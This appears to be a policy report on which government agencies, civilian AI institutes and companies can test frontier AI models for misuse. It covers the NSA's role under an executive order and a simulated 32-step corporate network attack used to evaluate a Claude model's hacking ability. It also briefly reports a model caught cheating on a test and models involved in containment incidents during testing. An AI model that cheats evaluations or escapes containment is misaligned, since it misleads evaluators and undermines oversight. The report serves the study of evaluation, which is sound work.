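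Other intelligence bodies have narrower needs. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses AI specialists to automate the analysis of imagery and maps. The CIA has a centre that follows foreign technology, which might help in forecasting what other countries' models will do. The National Reconnaissance Office, which operates spy satellites, has built a cluster of graphics processors called the Ultra Dense Environment. Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says* reports that the office uses it to test models for its own work, such as assigning tasks to satellites and combining data. Its engineers must therefore know how to run models on secure computers and measure their performance. That experience is useful, but they are checking whether a model is good enough to rely on, which doesn't require them to find the most it could do in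 an attacker's hands.

### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA a formal role in judging frontier models. Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to coordinate with other agencies and, within 60 days, set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The process also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

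A developer begins the process voluntarily by asking the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. These partners might include companies that run critical infrastructure and need time to fix their software. The public may get the model later still. The White House included a clause ruling out any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

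The NSA director's decision depends heavily on elicitation. Suppose the secret threshold were an eight-hour hacking task. By UK AISI's estimates for the best recent models, such a model would not qualify if testers allowed it 2.5 million tokens, but would qualify if they allowed 50 million. At the lower limit, the model would not be designated even if the testers were excellent hackers and had good test questions.

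The order omits details that would affect how well the NSA can do this. It provides for access to models that already qualify, but does not specify what the agency may examine while deciding whether a model qualifies. It also does not mention versions without safeguards or permission to fine-tune. The unpublished framework that followed may settle these points. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the order relies on existing budgets and does not make clear which organisations should do technical work, such as developing the benchmark, or what resources they should use.

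The order told the government's personnel office to expand the ways cybersecurity specialists can join federal agencies through the US Tech Force, a recruitment programme. It has no similar instruction for people who test or train AI models. Either the White House thought the agencies already had enough such people, or it regarded the task as mainly a cybersecurity problem.

All of this concerns hacking. The order creates no process for finding out whether a model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, although the danger is not remote. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, Anthropic said in a September 2026 report that it had stopped several scientists' attempts to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. Chemical testing has advanced outside the order. In October the contractor Scale AI published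 DualChem, a set of 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI.

Biology may get more attention from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump created in October under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its work includes biosecurity, and it has 120 days to make recommendations, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Those recommendations alone would not give any agency a team of biologists and machine learning specialists.

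### The testing programme since August

The government appears to have met its deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the framework was complete but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the measures used in testing were also secret. Late that month, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the NSA as taking a key role in the programme. Kosiba said talks with developers were under way but did not say whether the early-access arrangement was fully working or whether any company had used it.

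By mid-September the reviews appeared to have started. CBS News reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". This shows that at least one leading developer took part, but it is weak evidence that the review was good, because a developer might also find an undemanding review productive. Altman also spoke of working closely with "the safety institutes" in the United States and Britain, so civilian testers may have done much of the work. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even confirm that one took place.

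Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the framework's unclassified details to learn who takes part, on what terms, and what rules govern access to the models. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* names two White House offices and the Treasury and Commerce Departments as defendants. The NSA is not among them, so even a complete victory might reveal little about how the agency tests a model. The White House replied that some tests could contain classified information, and a spokesperson said the White House had no duty to broadcast everything that was unclassified.

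The clearest public example of the NSA judging what AI can do for an attacker came in December 2026, when the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies expected criminals and foreign adversaries to gain similar capabilities, and called for faster upgrades. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supported that call in a rare joint statement, according to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026).

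This episode is unusually well matched to the NSA's expertise. Making and breaking codes is the agency's oldest job, and its mathematicians are better placed than almost anyone to judge what a new attack on a cipher would mean. But the announcement credits the companies with making and disclosing the discoveries. Judging a discovery that a company brings to the agency mainly takes domain knowledge. The companies seem to have done the elicitation, which means getting the model to produce the discovery in the first place. The NSA may have already known about some of the weaknesses, or found them with its own models, and not disclosed them.

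### Chips and money

The agencies have had trouble running the newest models on their classified networks. In May 2026 the White House approved a confidential request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for intelligence agencies including the CIA and the NSA, according to a New York Times report relayed by Key4biz. A shortage of chips was limiting the agencies' ability to test or use recent models such as the latest versions of ChatGPT. Classified networks have to be physically separate from the public internet, so agencies cannot run them on ordinary rented commercial servers. The chips they wanted, Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors, also need data centres with liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. Even if Congress provided the money at once, Amazon and other suppliers would need a long time to build the data centres.

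For misuse testing, the chip shortage matters more than the cost. A full round of UK AISI's hacking tasks would cost about $3,550, so $9 billion would pay for roughly 2.5 million rounds. The agencies evidently want the chips mainly to use AI in their daily work. But an agency cannot send the questions in a classified benchmark to a company's ordinary servers, so it needs to run the model on a secure machine. If that machine is old, the model may run slowly, and testers who are short of time may cut its token budget or the number of attempts. The chip shortage can therefore cause under-elicitation even when the testers know how to avoid it. The effect varies by model. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, works better on the new chips but can also run on older ones.

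Two unnamed sources have also told reporters that the NSA is spending billions of dollars on model tests in 2026. The Pentagon declined to comment. If the figure is right, it is far more than running benchmarks could cost, so it presumably includes computers, contracts with developers or attempts to find flaws in the government's own networks. An agency that spends this much on testing takes the work seriously and can afford large token budgets and many repeated attempts.

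Money and computing remove some causes of testing errors, such as a low token limit, but not others, such as an unsuitable scaffold or undetected cheating. Meta had plenty of money and computing when it published the hacking scores that Project Naptime corrected. If an agency spends its money on contractors who design the tests and read the transcripts, it can be left with little skill of its own. How many people at the NSA have tested several generations of models, and how often they have caught a misleading result, would be a better guide to the agency's skill than its money and computing.

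### Hidden strength or hidden weakness

The NSA may be much better at testing models than its public record suggests. It has reason to hide success, since it would gain nothing by describing a new way to break into computers with AI. It also has people who could become good at eliciting hacking ability from models. Matishak reports that it recently revived Tailored Access Operations, its elite hacking group. If NSA hackers had as much practice building systems around language models as Project Naptime's researchers had, they could plausibly do as well, and they might also have real, undisclosed flaws to test with.

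Secrecy could equally be hiding a small and overworked team. The 2025 interviews suggest a shortage of staff, at least of people who combine AI with another field, and the agency has since been reorganised and lost some of its access to a leading model. Outsiders would have trouble spotting the resulting mistakes. If the NSA under-elicited a model and decided that it fell below the threshold, nobody outside the process would see the score or the settings behind it. A disaster might eventually expose the error, but it would stay hidden if somebody misused the model quietly or nobody misused it at all.

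The agency's reputation rests on hacking and code-breaking, so it is a poor guide to the agency's machine learning expertise. The agency is more likely than not to be strong in cyber testing, but its skill in those fields is no reason to expect the same in biology, where neither the order nor the public record gives it a role. The laboratories are more likely to be strong in biology, though the evidence about their work with language models is thinner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs purely on institutional faith. The same objection applies to a secret judgement that a model is safe to release.

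The government could answer part of it without revealing its test questions. UK AISI publishes the token budgets, number of attempts and scaffolds it uses, and notes when a score was still rising at the limit. For most hacking tests, an attacker would learn little from those settings that UK AISI has not already published. If the NSA disclosed the same settings for its own benchmark, machine learning specialists could at least judge whether it had tested the models hard enough.

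## How much of the expertise sits in civilian institutes and AI companies?

The claim that machine learning skill is concentrated outside the security agencies is hard to verify, because outsiders can't properly assess the skill inside them. UK AISI publishes its budget and many of its results, while the number of machine learning specialists at the NSA is secret. Outsiders can still check how many skilled people the civilian institutes have, what those people can do, what AI companies can do that the institutes cannot, and whether anyone acts on the results.

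### Two institutes of very different size

UK AISI is by far the larger of the two. In June 2026, it listed more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories, and funding of £66 million a year. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute also had priority access to Britain's public supercomputers and more than £15 million to give to outside researchers. Its published work, which other researchers can check, covers most of the machine learning needed to assess misuse, including token budgets, fine-tuning to recover hidden abilities, and trends in AI hacking skill.

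CAISI had just over 20 staff in November 2025. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led the OpenAI team that worked on making models behave as people intend. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, describes the centre as small but widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that hadn't yet been released. That is a lot of practice for such a small staff, though the count doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were. According to the Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that the centre was capable of sophisticated testing. He is well placed to know, but OpenAI may also prefer a familiar tester that can't block a release.

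Press reports disagree about how far CAISI's funding lags behind UK AISI's. In July 2026, Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while in November the Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. A loan probably explains the difference. IFP, an American think tank, calculates that CAISI had about $15 million in the 2026 financial year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI's £66 million is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.9 times $10 million. Transformer therefore seems to have included the loan, and the Associated Press seems to have left it out and rounded loosely. Both may have been right when published, because the loan covered only the 2025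 and 2026 financial years, and the 2026 year ended in September.

The difference is likely to grow. Britain's October budget gave UK AISI another £120 million, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* confirms, but neither report gives the period the money covers. It would nearly triple the institute's annual funding if spent in one year, or raise it by about 45 per cent if spread over four.

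CAISI's budget limits its hiring more than its computing. IFP estimates that each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year including overheads, so 20 of them would take up $7 million of the $10 million from Congress. Running a model is cheap by comparison. IFP points out that the work is in finding the scaffold that gets the most out of a model, and in reading hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether the model or the test caused a failure. IFP estimates that a minimal CAISI would cost $26 million a year, and one that could carry out all its assigned tasks would cost $84 million. IFP is campaigning for a larger CAISI, but it based the estimates partly on staffing at UK AISI and on conversations with evaluation organisations.

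These numbers support the claim that expertise is concentrated much better for Britain than for the United States. Most agencies would find it hard to match Britain's more than 100 technical staff in one place. But the NSA or one of the nuclear weapons laboratories could have a team as large as the American one, which has about 20 people, without outsiders knowing.

### A 32-step attack on a company network

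In April and May 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack. The published account shows in unusual detail what the institute's staff can do.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains why the usual capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text, were no longer enough. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each task tests a few skills in isolation, while a real intrusion requires dozens of connected actions. A model with a 95 per cent chance of completing each of 32 steps, and no retries, would complete all of them only 19 per cent of the time.

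*The Last Ones* has 32 such steps. The attacker starts with access to the network, as if it had already got past the outer defences. It has to explore the network, move between its computers and sections, and finally take control of all of it.

The evaluators instructed the model to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens in each of ten attempts. They recorded whether it finished and how many steps it completed. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. A test that recorded only complete attacks would have given Opus 4.6 a zero, the same score as a model that got stuck at the start, and evaluators couldn't have used that score to judge how close the next model might come to finishing.

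Some comparisons with older models are less certain. UK AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5, for example, 15 times with up to 10 million tokens but only five times with up to 100 million. Its chart marks where the number of attempts drops and shows the best and worst attempts as well as the average. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps near the token limit, so the institute expected it to do better with a larger budget.

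Anthropic later supplied a newer version of the model. UK AISI reported in May that this version finished *The Last Ones* in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished it in three of ten. The increase between Anthropic's two versions is weak evidence of improvement, because two versions that each had a 45 per cent chance of finishing would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The results on *Cooling Tower*, the simulation of industrial control systems, are stronger evidence, because the newer version finished it in three of ten attempts and no model had finished it before.

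The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones because they have no human defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, and said it would build tests with monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, came to a similar view of what tests need. They also saw one model save time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target, which evaluators would miss if they tested each model alone on a fresh network.

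Building this test required knowing both how an intruder would move through a company's network and how to run a model for tens of millions of tokens and work out where it got stuck. Nothing in the published design seems to depend on secrets, so a civilian institute can carry out most of a good assessment of hacking with unclassified knowledge. It has more trouble assessing how a model would do against a well-defended network, a question UK AISI left open. GCHQ and the NSA probably know more about such networks.

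### What AI companies can do that others cannot

AI companies almost certainly have more machine learning expertise than both institutes combined. They employ the people who trained the models, and those people can inspect a model's internal computations, fine-tune it on the company's own training system and test it at intervals during training. An outside tester usually gets a finished or nearly finished version for a few weeks. The company also knows which settings suit the model. OpenAI, for example, found that a standard scaffold was discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

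Competition keeps much of this knowledge inside the companies. IFP describes a large gap between what industry and government know about frontier models, and says that even publicly available knowledge tends to circulate among specialists without reaching officials. It says government briefings on the subject are infrequent because too few people in government can give them.

The drawback of relying on this expertise is that the companies judge their own products. An AI company that finds a dangerous ability may have to delay a release, pay for stronger safeguards or lose customers to a rival, so it has reason not to search thoroughly. It can also benefit from overstating the danger, since a frightening test result advertises a powerful model. Either bias can arise without anyone lying, because the company chooses how strong an attacker to imagine, how much effort to put into eliciting the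 model's abilities and where to set the danger threshold. OpenAI made all of these choices itself in its study of gpt-oss.

Outside testers find problems that companies' own staff have missed or left unfixed. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI's testing may have been weaker, or it may have reported its findings privately or tested for different things.

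AI companies, despite their expertise, have not always kept their own tests under control either. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing in 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News. These were failures to contain a model. Containing a model is a separate problem from judging what it can do, but people who measure hacking ability have to do both.

Scott Kupor, vice-chair of the US Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the government would not "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he discussed having independent auditors report to company boards, with the government able to check compliance. To check the auditors' work, the government would still need some people who could do the audits themselves.

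### Independent evaluators

Organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio also have some of the expertise. UK AISI checked its own trend against METR's data, and METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating. Because these organisations test models from several companies, they can notice when one model behaves unusually, whereas a company's staff mostly see that company's models.

Most of what outside evaluators can learn about an unreleased model depends on the company that made it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both promoted the work of independent evaluators, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit the evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. METR worked under similar limits when it reviewed OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. Evaluators also have a reason to avoid disputes with a company if they expect to need access to its next model.

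People testing a model for misuse need access to the steps it takes as well as its answers. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has written about how to test AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent asked to book a flight. The final booking might look right even though the agent made a serious mistake along the way, and only someone who reads all its steps would notice.

The civilian institutes have a stronger position because they are government bodies, but they also test unreleased models under voluntary agreements. UK AISI describes its access to companies' development methods as privileged, and both it and CAISI could lose such access.

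### CAISI's troubles in 2026

CAISI has had a year of disruption that would have damaged a much larger organisation. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer says his removal was attributed partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months after taking over, and the director of CAISI's parent body took charge temporarily, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. In May, officials had CAISI take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June they stopped it publishing model assessments. In August Congress began asking for an explanation, the Associated Press reported.

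In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information, citing a White House official, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If CAISI still had only about 20 staff, the three officials due to move would be a large part of its experience, though they might continue to direct its work from the White House.

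The decisions about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models show how little influence CAISI had. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, formally imposed the export controls on them. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities, and CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent and Wiles also seem to have made little use of the tests when they later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Transformer relied partly on other outlets and unnamed sources, so it may have missed private advice from CAISI. Still, its account is consistent with the halt to CAISI's public reports and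 with CAISI's exclusion from the section on AI threats in the June national-security memorandum.

None of this shows that CAISI's staff are bad at testing models. Nobody in the federal government or the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to them, however skilled they are. The administration also kept using them. CNA reports that CAISI plays a role in the framework for testing models before release. Executive Order 14409 does not mention CAISI, so if the government brought it in anyway, the security agencies may have lacked something it could provide, although officials may have wanted it mainly for its existing agreements with the companies. Some administration officials complained that the order set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

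UK AISI has no power to regulate AI companies either, yet Transformer judges it more influential. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ and advises British organisations on cyber defence. For about a year its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. An institute can evidently get its findings heard without legal powers if it has money, political support and staff with access to decision-makers.

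Britain's institute has also been disrupted. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that housed UK AISI, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute got a new director in August. Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. UK AISI was better placed than CAISI to absorb these changes because it had several times the staff and a large increase in funding on the way.

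Hogarth's warning matters more for CAISI. Skilled testers can earn more at an AI company, and IFP says CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than the normal federal maximum to compete. Some people accept lower pay for the chance to influence decisions or publish their work, but CAISI has lately offered less of both. The Associated Press reports that staff have left but doesn't say how many. A lack of authority can therefore lead to a lack of skill after a year or two.

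Bills in Congress deal more with authority and money than with expertise. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of its parent body. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with that money CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI oversee licensed auditors of AI companies, but lawmakers had not introduced it by July and its prospects looked poor.

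Bringing CAISI closer to the White House might give its results more weight. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials would alter or bury findings the technology industry disliked. If officials could suppress its results, CAISI would be a poor check on the companies, however well its staff could draw out a model's abilities.

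### Where civilian and security bodies overlap

Britain's civilian institute has had a director from an intelligence agency. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, took over in September 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* (October 2025). His government biography, *Interim Director*, confirms the GCHQ post. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, interpreted the appointment as a move towards security and defence and away from safety. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete, a longstanding government adviser on technology, replaced him, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

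British intelligence may have had serious machine learning research of its own before it lent anyone to UK AISI. The institute told Transformer that Beaumont had led a "cutting-edge AI research lab", and his LinkedIn page lists government roles since 2007, so the laboratory was probably a government one. His biography doesn't show whether it worked on language models, or how many people at GCHQ could test one today. But Beaumont returned after about 11 months in charge of the people who did the Mythos Preview evaluation, presumably with a good idea of how they work.

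UK AISI's connection to the national-security community involves more than one person. Its advisory board includes national-security leaders, some of its policy and operations staff come from that community, and the advertised job of permanent director included leading its engagement with national-security bodies. British intelligence can therefore already draw on some of the expertise that outsiders count as civilian, so counting the experts on each side is a poor way to measure the expertise available to GCHQ.

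In France, the national-security secretariat helps steer the AI evaluation institute, INESIA, while research and measurement bodies do the technical work. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, also led a risk analysis with the computer science institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE, the defence ministry's AI agency and others, and 19 countries co-signed it (ANSSI, 2025). ANSSI then used the analysis in a crisis exercise that brought together AI specialists and cybersecurity experts. Both the analysis and the exercise were about protecting AI systems from attackers. They are evidence that security officials and researchers can cooperate, but not that either group has measured how much a frontier model would help an attacker.

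## Can joint work replace expertise inside one agency?

A security agency short of machine learning specialists could pool staff with other agencies, work with an AI company, pay a contractor or research centre, or bring in company engineers for a few months. In each case, the agency has to deal with classification rules, which limit who may see secrets. It can bring the model to the people who hold the secrets, give outsiders a version of the secrets they are allowed to read, or get a clearance for someone who knows how to test models.

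| Arrangement | What crosses the boundary | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Interagency team | The model goes in, and unclassified conclusions come out | Cleared members from other agencies, if some of them can test models |
| Weapons laboratory and AI company | The model goes in, and warning signs, harmless substitute tasks or verdicts come out | The laboratory can check the weapons knowledge, and the company can check the machine learning |
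| Contractor or research centre | Cleared staff can receive both the model and the secrets, while uncleared staff get only an unclassified description of the threat | The agency that pays, if it can judge the testing |
| Seconded or cleared company staff | The engineer goes in, and what the engineer learns has to stay there | The engineer and agency colleagues, but not the engineer's employer |

### The NNSA and Anthropic's nuclear classifier

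Anthropic could not tell on its own whether its Claude models revealed useful information about nuclear weapons, because the people who would recognise it mostly work for governments. In April 2024 it began letting specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) red-team the models, that is, try to get dangerous answers out of them. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the specialists tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a top secret environment, where Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used before. There they could compare the models' answers with classified information without telling Anthropic what that information was.

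After a year of this, the two organisations started work on a filter. The NNSA drew up a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. To test it, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA and generated more, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 and says Anthropic invented them to protect its users' privacy. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

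Anthropic announced the results in August 2025. The classifier flagged 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and none of the harmless ones. It labelled the other 5.2 per cent of the concerning prompts as benign, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

These figures also reveal how many of the test prompts were harmless. Every error was a missed concerning prompt, so if h is the share of prompts that were concerning,

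0.052 × h = 1 − 0.962, which gives h ≈ 0.73.

Only about 80 of the 300 prompts, or 27 per cent, were therefore harmless. With no false alarms among 80 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Even 1 per cent would be a nuisance. If 100,000 people talked to Claude about nuclear subjects and ten of them wanted to build a weapon, the classifier at that rate would flag nine or ten of the ten, along with about 1,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

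The classifier did produce false alarms in live use. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these with a second step that summarises several flagged conversations together for more context. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. But Anthropic gave no detection rate for live conversations, which would be hard to measure because somebody would have to find the harmful conversations the classifier had missed.

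The project is good evidence that an agency can share useful knowledge without sharing its secrets, because recognising a suspicious question takes less sensitive information than answering it. The weak point is the NNSA's list, which shaped the classifier and probably also the prompts that tested it. If the list left out a route to a weapon, the classifier could miss conversations about it, and the test might contain no prompts that would expose the gap. Anthropic's staff would be unlikely to notice. The NNSA's staff might, but they were checking invented prompts rather than real users' questions.

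The project also provides little information about what Claude can do. The classifier sorts conversations by topic, whether or not Claude's answers would help anyone build a bomb. How well the filter works therefore doesn't show how dangerous the model is. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the company's filter.

The red-teaming came closer to a misuse assessment, but the NNSA and Anthropic do not appear to have published what the specialists found. It is also unclear whether the specialists had a version of Claude that did not refuse, how many attempts they made, or whether the model had any tools. Weapons scientists using an ordinary chat window could easily fail to draw out everything a model can do. Anthropic's engineers would be well placed to notice this, but only if they were allowed to see the transcripts.

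### Los Alamos and OpenAI

OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to measure uplift itself, apparently without exchanging any secrets. They chose a harmless laboratory task that requires some of the same skills as a harmful one. Los Alamos's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) explains that OpenAI contributed its models and insights into how they work. The laboratory provided technical expertise, designed the experiment, and paid for it from its own research fund.

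In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a study of both experts and novices, who would show their equipment to GPT-4o on camera and talk to it as they worked. The published study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), was much smaller. Its ten participants were Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had to insert a gene into *E. coli*, get the bacteria to produce proinsulin (the substance from which the body makes insulin), and prepare a sample for a machine that would confirm its presence. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet.

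On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed the three-day task, compared with one of the five without it. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for statistical significance. If o1 made no difference and four of the ten people would have succeeded anyway, at least three of those four would be in the o1 group by chance about 26 per cent of the time. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the result harder to interpret.

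Active Site, a non-profit organisation, ran a much larger study of the same question than a nuclear weapons laboratory and a leading AI company did together. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the 153 novices in its trial, described earlier, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with email and messaging blocked. For unclassified biology, at least, such a study does not require a partnership with a security agency.

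The Los Alamos researchers learned more from watching people than from counting successes. In early trials, the version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. People found the video and audio distracting and mostly went back to reading text. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the red-button problem, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down. A written biology test would not have revealed any of this, and evaluators need this kind of information to judge how a real novice would use a model. The researchers now recommend studying how uplift happens at each stage of a task rather than running ever larger trials to get a statistically significant result.

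The partnership was slow. Seventeen months passed between the announcement and the paper, and by then OpenAI had released newer models than o1. But all four authors worked at Los Alamos, so OpenAI did not write up the test of its own model. They also published their method, so outsiders can check it.

### Other agencies, contractors and borrowed staff

CAISI leads the main interagency effort, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its founding members in November 2024 as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. Each was to lend expertise and equipment, and together they would develop tests, assess risks and red-team models. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants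 from more than ten agencies.

Joint work is the neatest solution on paper, because it keeps the secrets inside the government and lets the agencies that understand the threats work with CAISI, which tests models every week. But CAISI's few staff would be spread thinly across ten partners, and only those with the right clearances could see the secret part of the work. NIST's list describes what members were supposed to contribute, which is weak evidence of what they have done. The taskforce does not seem to have published a misuse assessment under its name. The October 2026 guidance on AI incidents from the NSA, CAISI and CISA shows that the agencies can write technical advice together, but it isn't a misuse assessment.

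Contractors are another source of skill. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI developers and governments, has worked with CAISI since February 2025. Its *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes a division of labour in which the company builds the benchmarks and does the technical testing, while the government supplies subject expertise and interprets the results. This is a vendor's account, from a post recommending that the government use more outside evaluators. The account is plausible, but an agency that only interprets the results relies on Scale to choose a suitable scaffold and token budget. CAISI could spot a poor choice because its own staff test models, but an agency without such staff probably could not.

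Scale AI also argues that the American government depends too much on AI developers to assess and disclose the risks of their own models. The criticism is fair, but hiring Scale would only partly solve the problem. Scale says it has worked with the leading developers since 2023, which gives it some reason not to upset the companies it would be testing.

Bringing company engineers into an agency would avoid some of these problems, because someone with both a clearance and elicitation skills could read a model's transcripts next to the secret answer key. But company engineers can't use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the usual American route for lending staff to the government. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the LawAI (Institute for Law and AI) report containing the 2025 interviews described earlier, explains that the Act covers staff from universities, non-profits and research centres,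 but not from for-profit companies. An agency can appoint company engineers as temporary experts instead, but the rules forbid them from doing work that its regular employees already do. Engineers would also need clearances and have to satisfy conflict-of-interest rules, and most would eventually return to a company whose models they had judged.

### The cryptography statement

The December 2026 statement on cryptography, described earlier, was a public assessment that three American agencies, including the NSA, made with AI companies. They found no immediate and widespread threat. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* contrasts this finding with a separate statement in which the NSA called the companies' discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat".

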